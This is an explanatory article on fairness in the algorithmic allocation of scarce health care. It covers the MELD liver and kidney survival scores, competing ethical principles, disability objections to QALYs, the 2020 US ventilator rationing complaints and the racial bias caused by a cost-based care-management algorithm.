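# Fairness in the algorithmic allocation of scarce health care, and the concerns of patients with serious illness

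## What does it mean to allocate scarce care by algorithm?

Health services often have less of a treatment than their patients need. An allocation algorithm is any fixed computational procedure that ranks or selects patients for scarce care. It can be a points score that a nurse could add up on paper or a statistical model fitted to thousands of medical records. Transplant services use these procedures to order their waiting lists. Hospitals use them to identify patients for palliative care, which aims to improve comfort and quality of life in serious illness. Insurers and public programmes use them to decide how much nursing or home help a person receives. Disputes about their fairness concern distributive justice (who ends up with what) and procedural fairness (how an institution makes and explains a decision, and whether a patient can challenge it).

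In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get dialysis, relying heavily on notions of social worth weighted towards economic status (Das, 2022, *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*). Part of the appeal of a formula is that a published rule leaves less room for that kind of favouritism, though Das cautions that an appearance of objectivity can also hide biases.

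### Two kinds of scarcity

Some resources are absolutely scarce, meaning that no amount of money can produce one when a patient needs it. Organs are the clearest example. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Hospitals also cannot stockpile organs. A liver does not survive freezing and has to reach its recipient within several hours, according to *Questions and Answers About Liver Allocation*, a patient guide from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US matching system. Intensive-care beds are similarly scarce during an epidemic, because hospitals cannot build and staff a new ward within a day.

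Palliative-care teams and home-care hours are scarce because of a budget or a staffing plan. More money would buy more of them within months, so somebody has chosen the amount. The question with a donated liver is which patient gets it, but a patient who loses out on home-care hours can also ask why the programme pays for so few, and even a fair ranking of patients doesn't answer that. The line between these two kinds of scarcity is blurred, since the number of intensive-care beds depends on earlier budgets and the supply of organs has grown over a decade of rising donation.

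### Who counts as seriously ill

In a 2018 definition reproduced in a National Academies presentation, Kelley and colleagues describe a serious illness as a health condition that carries a high risk of death and either harms the person's daily function or quality of life or puts excessive strain on caregivers. Medical records seldom mention caregivers' strain, so programmes rely on things they can count instead.

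Who counts as seriously ill depends on the criteria used. In *Potential quality indicators for seriously ill home care clients*, researchers in Ontario classed 14,312 home-care clients, 5.4% of the total, as seriously ill because they had a prognosis of six months or less, a high score on a scale of health instability, or both. Only 17.8% met both criteria, and using prognosis alone would have excluded about two-thirds of the group. In *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, another team used a list of diagnoses, such as cancer and heart failure, and required either a sufficient level of severity or an age of 75 or more.

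### One liver decision, step by step

A hypothetical fifty-year-old woman with cirrhosis is waiting for a liver transplant in the United States. Her place in the queue depends mainly on her Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which runs from 6 (less ill) to 40 (gravely ill).

Designers of an allocation score must first choose its prediction target, the quantity the model is built to predict. MELD, which the US transplant network uses to allocate livers, predicts death on the waiting list within 90 days. It therefore prioritizes urgency and does not consider how long a patient would live with the new liver. For some kidneys, the same network instead uses predicted survival after the transplant. The UK's liver service uses a transplant benefit score, which subtracts predicted survival without a given liver from predicted survival with it. Which of these aims is right is an ethical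 question that accurate prediction cannot answer. In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ scores, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting an outcome well does not by itself justify using a score to allocate organs. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) examined 75 papers in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* and found that only about a third considered ethical issues when choosing the goal.

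The next step is to gather records, and the designers must decide which facts about her will count. The current version, MELD 3.0, uses five blood tests and her sex. Its developers left out fluid in the abdomen and mental confusion, both signs of advanced liver disease, because doctors judge them subjectively. They preferred numbers that every hospital can report and an auditor can check.

Doctors use one of those numbers, creatinine, as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how well the kidneys work. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, so a person with little muscle produces less of it, and her kidneys can look healthier than they are. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), a briefing for the network's board, cites research in which women scored 1 to 2.4 points below men with similar kidney function. The network's liver committee agreed that muscle mass was the underlying problem,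 but judged that measurements of it were neither widely available nor objective. It considered height and sex as proxies for muscle mass and chose sex to correct the score.

Records can also be wrong or incomplete. The study of patients "not marked deceased" concerns seriously ill people who had died but whose health system still listed them as alive. A model trained on such records would count some deaths as survivals. When a US kidney patient's file lacks a factor that the survival score requires, the matching system treats the patient as outside the group with priority for the best kidneys. This rule reflects a choice to let missing data count against the patient.

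Then comes the fitting. The developers of MELD 3.0 took adults who had joined the waiting list between 2016 and 2018 and used a Cox model, a standard method for relating patients' characteristics to the time until an event, to estimate how strongly each test predicted death. The result, with ln for the natural logarithm, is:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine)

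Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and albumin is a protein that the liver makes. People chose the formula's limits, although its weights came from data. For instance, the published formula had no maximum score, but the committee capped it at 40 to match the existing system, so patients whose results would put them well above 40 get the same score as those who just reach it.

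People also chose how simple the model should be. Dale and colleagues describe a machine-learning alternative to MELD, the Optimized Prediction of Mortality score, which reduced deaths in simulations run by its developers. The network adopted MELD 3.0 instead because outsiders could verify and understand it. For lungs, people set the top-level weights themselves, since no dataset could yield them. Since 2023, the US lung score has given 25% each to survival on the waiting list, survival after transplant and patient access, 15% to biological disadvantages such as a rare blood type, and 10% to the efficiency of placing the organ.

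Suppose the woman's bilirubin is 4.0, her INR 1.8, her creatinine 1.2, her sodium 132 and her albumin 2.8. Her score would be about 24.5, while a man with the same results would score about 23.2.

Computing the score is the only mechanical step, and another rule turns the score into an offer. When a donor liver becomes available, the matching system screens out incompatible patients and ranks the rest by urgency, distance from the donor hospital and blood type, using waiting time only to break ties. Including distance in the ranking gives up some priority for urgent patients in exchange for a fresher organ, and people had to decide how much to give up.

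Other systems use a cut-off. Under OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025), adults whose predicted survival is in the top 20% get priority for the top 20% of donor kidneys. The score is based on age, diabetes, years on dialysis and any earlier organ transplant. In the guide's worked examples, a 52-year-old without diabetes who has not started dialysis scores 18% and qualifies for priority, while a 22-year-old with type 1 diabetes, two earlier transplants and almost seven years of dialysis scores 32% and does not. OPTN acknowledges that the score separates patients at the extremes better than similar patients, and gives this as a reason for using only two broad groups, but patients just above and just below the 20% cut-off are also similar.

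Finally, a clinician can accept the result or try to override it. Some conditions, such as liver cancer, threaten a patient's life without raising MELD much. These patients can get an exception score, usually three points below the median score of recent liver recipients near the donor hospital. Because that median varies, the patient's exact score is unknown until a particular liver becomes available, according to OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25*. For unusual cases, the transplant team can apply to a national review board and appeal if the board refuses. The judgement at this step is about who may override the score, and how often. Cafarella reports that almost two-thirds of liver candidates under 12 were on the list with an exception score, which he takes as a clear sign that the children's formula needed work. After the ranking, surgeons must still decide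 quickly whether the organ suits their patient. If they decline, the offer moves to the next candidate's hospital.

### From blood tests to language models

MELD is among the simpler allocation schemes. Kidney schemes tend to add up points for many considerations. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant first offers kidneys to patients who are exceptionally hard to match or have waited seven years or more. It ranks everyone else by a points total that covers waiting time, tissue match, age, location and several other factors. This total combines weighted reasons for giving a patient priority and doesn't have to predict anything.

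A learned risk model gets its weights from past records, often using far more inputs than a person could follow. In *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction*, researchers combined several such models to flag adults at high risk of dying within a year. They then asked primary care doctors at four Brigham and Women's Hospital practices whether the flagged patients needed a conversation about serious illness or other palliative help. The question mattered because the models predicted death, not the pain, breathlessness and distress that a palliative team treats.

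Someone could also describe two patients to a general-purpose language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to requests, and ask which of them should have the last intensive-care bed. Nobody has then fixed a target, a set of weights or a cut-off, and a small change in the wording of the request might change the answer. This probably doesn't count as an allocation algorithm unless the hospital keeps the model, the wording and the way of interpreting the reply constant. Haller, Brazhnik and Fenton (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Decision‐Making for End‐Stage Organ Failure*, want language models to have a more modest role, helping a care team fit treatment to one patient's prognosis and values while clinicians keep the final decision.

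### Two ways to check a score

A risk model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so about 30% of the patients in a group assigned a 30% risk should have the event. A false negative is a patient who needed the resource but whom the score did not flag. A perfectly calibrated score can still produce many false negatives. Suppose a palliative team has room for 20 patients out of a group of 100, and the hospital flags those with the highest predicted risk of death within a year.

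| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths within a year | Patients with severe symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (flagged) | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 10% (not flagged) | 80 | 8 | 18 |

Half of the first group died and a tenth of the second, as predicted, so calibration is perfect. If "needing" palliative care means being in the last year of life, 18 people needed it and the score missed 8. If it means having severe symptoms, 30 people needed it and the score missed 18. The hospital could reduce the number of people missed by choosing a better target or hiring a bigger team, but not by improving the calibration.

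Real scores often fail on calibration as well. The old liver score for children underpredicted deaths on the waiting list by as much as 17%, according to Cafarella. Dale and colleagues report a test of the earlier US lung score on more than 11,000 candidates, which found larger errors for sicker patients. The score underestimated survival after transplant by 10 days for low-risk patients and by 70 days for high-risk ones. It also underestimated how long the sickest would live without a transplant. Dale and colleagues conclude that the score pushed the sickest patients down the list. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the formula subtracted survival on the waiting list from survival after transplant, so the first error lowered these patients' scores while the second raised them.

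### Why seriously ill patients are especially exposed

For these patients, a mistake may be impossible to correct in time. US liver patients in the most urgent category, those with sudden liver failure, are unlikely to live more than a few days without a transplant. MELD estimates the risk of death over only the next three months. An appeal that succeeds after a few weeks can come too late for someone near the top of that scale.

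Seriously ill patients' prognosis can count for or against them in allocation decisions. A high risk of death moves a patient up the liver list and may bring a palliative-care referral, while a short predicted survival moves a patient back in the queue for the best kidneys. In the US kidney system, years on dialysis earn a patient waiting-time points but also worsen their survival score.

These patients also cannot easily get care elsewhere. Most countries do not allow organs to be bought and sold, although Das notes that Iran has a market for kidneys. Moving to another hospital can help a great deal. ABC News quotes a kidney specialist, Syed Ali Husain, on a study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between US centres in how quickly patients get a transplant. Katherine Screws, a patient from Phoenix, got a rare intestine transplant after joining the waiting list at more than one hospital.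 But joining several lists takes strength, money and someone to travel with, and Dale and colleagues point out that poorer patients who need a heart transplant often cannot afford it.

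## Which ethical principles say who should come first?

The US liver score favours urgency and the kidney score favours long survival, which are different moral ideas. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009), the usual starting point for comparing such ideas, sorts eight principles into four families: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness.

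They deny that "medical need" can settle who should come first. A surgeon can use medical facts to estimate how long a patient will live with a new heart, but somebody still has to decide how much those years should count. They also distinguish insufficient principles, which leave out something that matters, from flawed ones, which give weight to something that does not. An insufficient principle can still be useful alongside others, but a flawed one distorts any system that includes it.

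Suppose four people need the same treatment and a hospital has enough for one. Without it, Ben will die within weeks, while the others could live about two more years. Chloe has waited longest. Dev has a long-standing disability that the treatment will not change, and the hospital rates a year of his life at 0.6 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

| Patient | Age | Survival without treatment | Years gained with treatment | Quality of those years |
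|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | about 2 years | 30 | 1 |
| Ben | 64 | a few weeks | 10 | 1 |
| Chloe | 45 | about 2 years | 15 | 1 |
| Dev | 50 | about 2 years | 20 | 0.6 |

### Equal chances

A lottery would give each of the four a 25% chance. Its defenders start from the patients' equal moral status. All four want to go on living, and their wishes deserve equal respect. A lottery also needs almost no information, is hard to corrupt and stops a trivial difference between two patients from deciding who lives. The standard objection is that it ignores important differences too. Persad and colleagues think it wrong to draw lots between a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain four months. They would use a lottery only for patients whose claims are roughly equal.

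Under first come, first served, Chloe gets the treatment. The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung and intensive-care specialists, has defended the queue for intensive-care beds as a "natural lottery". The rule also spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. But people with money, information and transport reach the queue earlier, and some join several transplant lists. Persad and colleagues therefore call the principle flawed in practice and exclude it. *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions* (Persad, 2017) softens this a little, allowing that a queue might be reasonable if its designers could prevent serious unfairness. One kind of unfairness is hard to prevent when patients are seriously ill, because some of them, like Ben, would die while waiting.

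### Who is worst off?

If the sickest patient comes first, Ben gets the treatment. This principle reflects what ethicists call the rule of rescue, the conviction that we must try to save someone who is about to die. Emergency departments treat the sickest first, and liver and heart transplant services largely do too. Another argument for the principle is that healthier patients might recover on their own, or a new treatment might save them later.

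Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first. The principle ignores how patients fare after treatment, but they think that fault alone would only make it insufficient. Their more serious objection is that how sick someone is today is arbitrary when a shortage is permanent. If Ben gets the treatment now, in two years Chloe will be as ill as he is now, and saving her then will mean refusing someone else. The principle also invites cheating, and some transplant centres have misrepresented their patients' condition to get them organs.

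Much of this argument depends on how long the shortage lasts. During a three-week surge in an intensive-care unit, a patient who can wait may well find a free bed later, and Persad accepts that treating the sickest first can make sense in short-term scarcity. But the shortage of livers never ends, and he thinks the principle comes close to a factual mistake there if it assumes that less sick patients will get a liver later. Some of his critics still hold that the worst off are those who are sickest now.

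The alternative is to compare whole lives. Persad's example is a 24-year-old who will die in a year and a 74-year-old who will die tomorrow. The older patient is in more danger, but the younger one will have had far less life. On this view Ana is the worst off of the four, and the youngest patient should come first. But taken strictly, this principle would give most scarce treatment to infants, ignore prognosis and exclude older people.

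The fair-innings argument takes its name from cricket, where an innings is a player's turn to bat. In the philosopher John Harris's 1980s version, everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have had a reasonable span of life, which he put at about 70 years. After that, they give way to people who have not yet reached that age. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, suggests that the threshold might now be 80 or 85. All four patients are under 70, so Harris's rule gives them equal claims. If the threshold were 60, Ben would give way to the other three.

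The economist Alan Williams proposed a version of this idea that counts health as well as years. His *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) described a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, and that anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". This version can favour Dev, because after decades of impaired health he has fallen further short of a fair innings than his age suggests. Any fixed span also quickly becomes outdated. Hazra and colleagues (2018) revisited Williams's argument when 125 million people were 80 or older, a number the United Nations expected to triple by 2050, and disputed the idea that longer lives place an unfair burden on the young.

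### The most benefit

Anyone who wants to do the most good with a scarce treatment has to choose what to count, and counting lives seems simplest. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a rescuer who can reach only one of two boats, one holding a single sailor and the other holding five. He argued that treating the six as equals means tossing a coin, which gives each a 50% chance. Savulescu replies with John Rawls's question of what rule people would choose if they did not know which person they would turn out to be. A sailor who did not know which of the six they were would want the rescuer to go to the five, because the chance of being saved is then five in six.

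This does not help the hospital choose, because it can save only one patient whatever it does. Saving the most lives can also conflict with saving the most years of life. Persad notes that surgeons can sometimes add more total years of life by giving both of a donor's lungs to one patient, but they save more people by giving one lung each to two.

If the hospital counts years of life gained, Ana comes first with 30, followed by Dev with 20, Chloe with 15 and Ben with 10. Courts have accepted similar reasoning. In 1995 an English health authority refused to pay for a second bone marrow transplant for Jaymee Bowen, a child with leukaemia, because of its cost and its low chance of success. The judge who rejected her father's case said that a limited budget had to serve "the maximum advantage of the maximum number of patients". The usual objection is that a total doesn't reflect who gets the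 benefit, so an extra year for someone who has already lived many years counts as much as one for someone who would otherwise die young.

The fourth family of principles favours people for their social usefulness. A health service might put vaccine workers first in a pandemic because they will save other people, or favour past organ donors because of what they gave up. If Chloe were a nurse who needed a drug against a spreading infection, she might come first because she could treat many others once she recovered. But officials may end up judging whose life is respectable. When Seattle's dialysis committee favoured parents and churchgoers, a critic remarked that the region was no place for a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau to have failing kidneys. Persad and colleagues would use the principle only in public health emergencies, or for people who cannot be replaced and have made a serious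 sacrifice.

### Weighting years by quality and severity

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by its health-related quality, from 1 for full health to 0 for death. On a British scale that Persad and colleagues cite, moderately impaired mobility has a weight of 0.85, so ten years with that impairment count as 8.5 healthy years. Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments that do different things, such as a drug that lengthens life and an operation that relieves pain. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence relies on QALYs when it advises the NHS on which treatments to fund.

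Weighting changes the order of the four patients. Dev's 20 years become 12 QALYs, so he drops below Chloe, who still has 15. Ana has 30 and Ben 10.

Persad and colleagues object more strongly to the rule of producing as many QALYs as possible than to the QALY as a measure. Curing a few people of appendicitis could produce the same total as capping the teeth of a great many, though only the appendicitis treatment saves lives. They think people, not QALYs, deserve equal treatment.

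Several countries soften the rule by giving extra weight to severity, so a health service can sometimes fund a treatment that would otherwise cost too much for its benefit. Norway weighs health benefit, resources and severity. It measures severity as absolute QALY shortfall, the number of QALYs a person can expect to lose to an illness (Stenmarck and colleagues, 2024, *"It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is"*). The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall, which divides that loss by the QALYs the person could have expected without the illness. The UK combines the two measures, and Sweden ranks severity in words, from low to very high.

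The choice of measure matters a good deal to someone like Ben. Suppose he and Ana would each have lived in full health to 80 without this illness. Ana had 50 healthy years ahead of her and will get two, so her absolute shortfall is 48 QALYs. Ben had 16 and will lose nearly all of them, so his is about 16. By Norway's measure, Ana's condition is three times as severe as Ben's, although he will be dead within weeks. Ben's is slightly more severe by the Dutch measure, at close to 100% against her 96%.

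Dev's priority depends on the comparison. His shortfall is about 29 QALYs measured against a healthy man of 50, but only about 17 against the life he could expect before he fell ill.

Neither formula matches very well what people ordinarily mean by severity. Stenmarck and colleagues held group interviews with 59 members of the Norwegian public in 2021 and asked what severity meant to them. Some participants treated it as an objective fact about a disease, while others thought only the ill person could judge it. Participants also talked about the effects on work, family and society.

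### Combining the principles

Since each principle leaves something out, most real systems mix several. US organ allocation has long combined principles through points, and Persad and colleagues like the flexibility, because designers can turn any principle into points and change its weight later. But they object that the systems in use when they wrote included the two principles they consider flawed, waiting time and sickest first. Those systems also let one patient receive a heart, a lung and a liver that could have saved three people.

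Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines priority for the young, prognosis, saving the most lives and a lottery for close calls. It considers people's usefulness only in an emergency. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the best chance, with less priority for infants and older people. They rank adolescents above infants because a teenager has received years of care and education, and has made plans that an early death would frustrate. They reply to the charge of ageism by arguing that everyone passes through every age, so favouring a 25-year-old over a 65-year-old is unlike favouring one race or sex over another.

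Ana would come first under this system. Second place is less clear, because Chloe is five years younger than Dev but he would gain five more years. Persad and colleagues describe their proposal as "not an algorithm, but a framework". It gives no weights for settling this, so a programmer who wanted to turn it into a score would have to invent them.

Persad later called several rival mixtures of principles reasonable, including ones that give more priority to small children. He would not accept a system that puts the sickest first or gives no priority to the young. Surveys show some public support for favouring both the severely ill and the young, but he argues that surveys show only what people think is right.

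### The objection from disability

Dev drops below Chloe because of a disability that has nothing to do with the illness he needs treated. He has already lived with the disability, and now the hospital counts it against him again. Harris pressed this objection against QALYs for decades. In Savulescu's account of the argument, a life matters because the person living it values it, and a disabled person can value life as much as anyone else. Persad and colleagues, who are willing to count prognosis, partly agree. Someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair may reasonably want another year as much as a person who walks.

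Leaving out the quality weight does not fully answer the objection, because many disabilities and chronic illnesses also shorten life. If Dev's condition cut his gain from 20 years to 14, Chloe would rank above him on plain life-years too. More generally, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) point out in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* that a rule based on survival can unintentionally conflict with equal treatment, because some disabilities are associated with lower chances of survival.

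Savulescu gives the example of heart transplants, which only about a third of the children who need them get. A study of major US children's centres found just 26 patients with Down syndrome on their waiting lists between 1992 and 2020, although about half of children born with the syndrome have heart defects. The outcomes of those 26 were comparable to those of other children. They were a selected group, so the result does not show how every child with the syndrome would fare, but it is evidence against a blanket assumption that a heart would be wasted on them.

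But Harris's position implies that a baby with trisomy 18, a condition that brings profound intellectual disability and very often death in childhood, should have the same chance of a heart as any other baby. It implies the same for a patient whose brain injury has left almost no consciousness. Many people who reject Dev's 0.6 would hesitate to accept this. Most replies to the objection therefore try to limit the use of prognosis and quality without giving them up entirely.

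One reply is to drop the quality weights, which would put Dev back above Chloe. But a plain count of years leaves out the benefit of care that relieves suffering without lengthening life, which is much of what palliative care does. Raising the quality of a dying patient's last year from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.3 QALYs but no life-years. A health service could keep the weights for measuring such relief and still count every added year of life as a full year.

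Defenders of the QALY think critics overstate the problem. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, announced in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) that research in its journal, *Value in Health*, had found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. That could be true when QALYs are used, as they usually are, to compare treatments for whole groups of patients. But when the hospital uses them to choose between Dev and Chloe, Dev's disability puts him behind her.

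Another reply is to consider only short-term survival, such as whether the patient will leave hospital alive. If all four would probably survive the treatment, Dev ranks equally with everyone else. But Ana, who would gain 30 years, also ranks equally with Ben, who would gain ten, and the hospital needs a lottery or a queue to choose among the four.

A hospital could also cap the years of benefit it counts for each patient. With a cap of 15 years, Ana, Chloe and Dev would tie and Ben would still be last. If the hospital instead counted only benefit within the next five years, Ben would gain almost five years of life and the others only three, since they could live for two years without treatment. The hospital would still be maximising benefit, but it would treat Ben, the sickest patient, first.

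### The 2020 complaints about ventilators

In 2020 this became a legal dispute in the United States, when states feared that Covid-19 would leave them short of ventilators. A coalition of national disability groups filed nearly a dozen complaints against state rationing plans, according to *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), a statement from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a member of the coalition. The complaints went to the civil rights office of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, a complaint from Alabama and others like it prompted the office to issue guidance on March 28 that hospitals could not put disabled or older people at the back of the line.

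The first cases concerned outright exclusions. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), a 2010 document allegedly allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia", and appeared to treat age as a possible ground for exclusion. Alabama had published new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some state web pages. In April the state agreed to remove them and not to use such exclusions or age cut-offs in future. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that Pennsylvania settled eight days later. The state's guidelines had listed particular impairments that lowered a patient's priority, and it replaced the list with individual assessments.

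Tennessee's settlement in June went further by addressing prognosis itself. The state dropped its exclusions for particular diagnoses, and the complaint had named advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer and dementia among the conditions at stake. The state also removed long-term life expectancy from its plan, leaving only the risk of imminent death, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020). Doctors could no longer give patients lower priority because age or disability meant they would need a ventilator for longer. People who brought their own ventilators to hospital would keep them.

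Tennessee also had to adjust its scoring tool, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates how badly six organ systems are failing. Part of the score depends on whether a patient can speak normally, so someone who has never spoken can look closer to death than they are. DREDF explained that the coalition worried more broadly that predictions of long-term survival leave room for guesswork and for stereotypes about how long and how well disabled people live.

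Utah accepted similar terms in August 2020. By May 2021, plans in North Carolina, Arizona, two Texas regions and the Indian Health Service had followed, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). HHS closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania and Tennessee cases without a finding of liability. The settlements changed written plans but did not produce a court ruling on whether counting long-term survival is discrimination.

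Savulescu describes a different approach in Britain. Many people there believed that an age limit on ventilators would be unlawful, so doctors used "frailty", which the law did not list as a protected characteristic. He argues that frailty stood in for the chance, length and quality of survival, the same considerations that the American complainants were challenging.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars organisations that receive HHS money from denying disabled people equal access to care by relying on a measure that counts their extra years of life as worth less because of a disability. This seems to forbid multiplying Dev's 20 years by a quality weight of 0.6 to put him behind Chloe. Other uses of value assessment remain lawful, according to Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act*, so an insurer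 could presumably still use QALYs to measure relief from pain.

Texas and other states challenged the wider set of regulations, and in September 2026 a federal judge struck down the requirements on community integration, the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026) reported. The ban on discounting survived because the judge had approved a settlement that left the rest of the regulations unchanged, according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026).

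### Carrying past disadvantage forward

Another objection would apply even if nobody discounted a disabled person's years. Cost-effectiveness means health gained for the money spent, and past injustice can affect both the gain and the cost. Suppose two women have the same cancer, but one could not afford treatment for her diabetes for years, and the damage makes her cancer care harder. Her cancer treatment costs $60,000 and yields two QALYs, or $30,000 per QALY. The other woman's costs $40,000 and yields four, or $10,000 per QALY. A funder that ranks them by cost-effectiveness gives the first woman lower priority because of care she did not get earlier.

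Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a philosophical review of whether AI could help decide when to stop treatment. They add that a condition may be expensive to treat because researchers neglected the people who have it. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients whom a model rates as hopeless, those patients die, and their deaths go into the records used to train the next model.

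They do not think this rules out prediction. Doctors already make such decisions by individual judgement, which is prone to bias and harder to inspect than a model. Predictions based on a patient's own details may treat her more fairly than an average for her group, and developers can give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. They concede that removing race or sex from the data is not enough, since other facts can stand in for them. These replies are arguments about what careful design could achieve, and Prince and colleagues say they knew of no AI model that evaluated cost and effectiveness together.

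Some of the unfairness in allocation scores is error, which better measurement can reduce. The Network for Public Health Law cites a 2021 study which found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with white patients, which put Black patients at a disadvantage in rationing plans that relied on it. The two women with cancer are a harder case, because the predictions about them may be accurate. A funder that thinks the result unjust has to change how it uses those predictions, for instance by giving extra weight to patients who have had the fewest years of good health.

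## How can a neutral-looking score put some patients at a disadvantage?

### Cost in place of need

The best-known unfair score in American health care did not use race. Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to the data that went into the algorithm, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health.

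The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

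The problem was that the algorithm was designed to predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year. It predicted cost well. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work, child care, mistrust and discrimination by doctors. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate forecast of spending made Black patients look healthier than they were.

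An ordinary accuracy check would not have caught this. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

To estimate the effect on places, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The Black share of the flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could do that well, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict. In a more realistic experiment, they trained three new models on the same records, again without race, each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

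| Prediction target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital comparing the first two columns could reasonably defend any of these models. The last column differs almost twofold.

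Having a doctor make the final decision helped very little here, though hospitals often point to this when people worry about a score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the programme enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn names at random within each band of scores, at the rate it actually enrolled people from that band, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

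The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health instead of future cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The revised algorithm used the same kinds of input and still left race out.

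These figures describe the product as it was about a decade ago, and its maker had started fixing the problem before the study appeared. In June 2026 Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. The underlying mistake is still easy to make, because spending is the easiest data to find in an insurer's files. A score's target can also treat patients unequally along lines other than race, as with the UK liver score, which counts survival only up to five years.

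### Patients with no score

A hospital can choose a sensible target and still leave people out because it knows too little about them. One hospital in Pittsburgh used a model, the Serious Illness Risk Indicator, to predict which adult inpatients would die within 90 days. Staff made a special effort to hold goals-of-care conversations with patients whose predicted risk was above 30%. In these conversations, a clinician asks what matters most to the patient and which treatments they would refuse, and writes the answers in the record.

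Piscitello, Schell, Schenker and two colleagues studied 13,710 patients admitted between July 2021 and December 2022. The model had rated 3,643 of them as high risk and given the other 10,067 no score because their records held too little data. The patients without scores were younger than the high-risk patients (median age 60 against 72), more often non-White (29% against 13%), and more often on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes (22% against 9%).

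High-risk patients had 2.5 times the odds of a documented goals-of-care conversation. When the researchers matched patients who were about equally ill, the odds were still 2.1 times as high. A companion study of the 3,643 high-risk patients, *Artificial intelligence for better goals of care documentation* (2024), found that 28% had a documented conversation. If that rate also held among the matched high-risk patients, roughly 16% of similar patients without scores would have had one.

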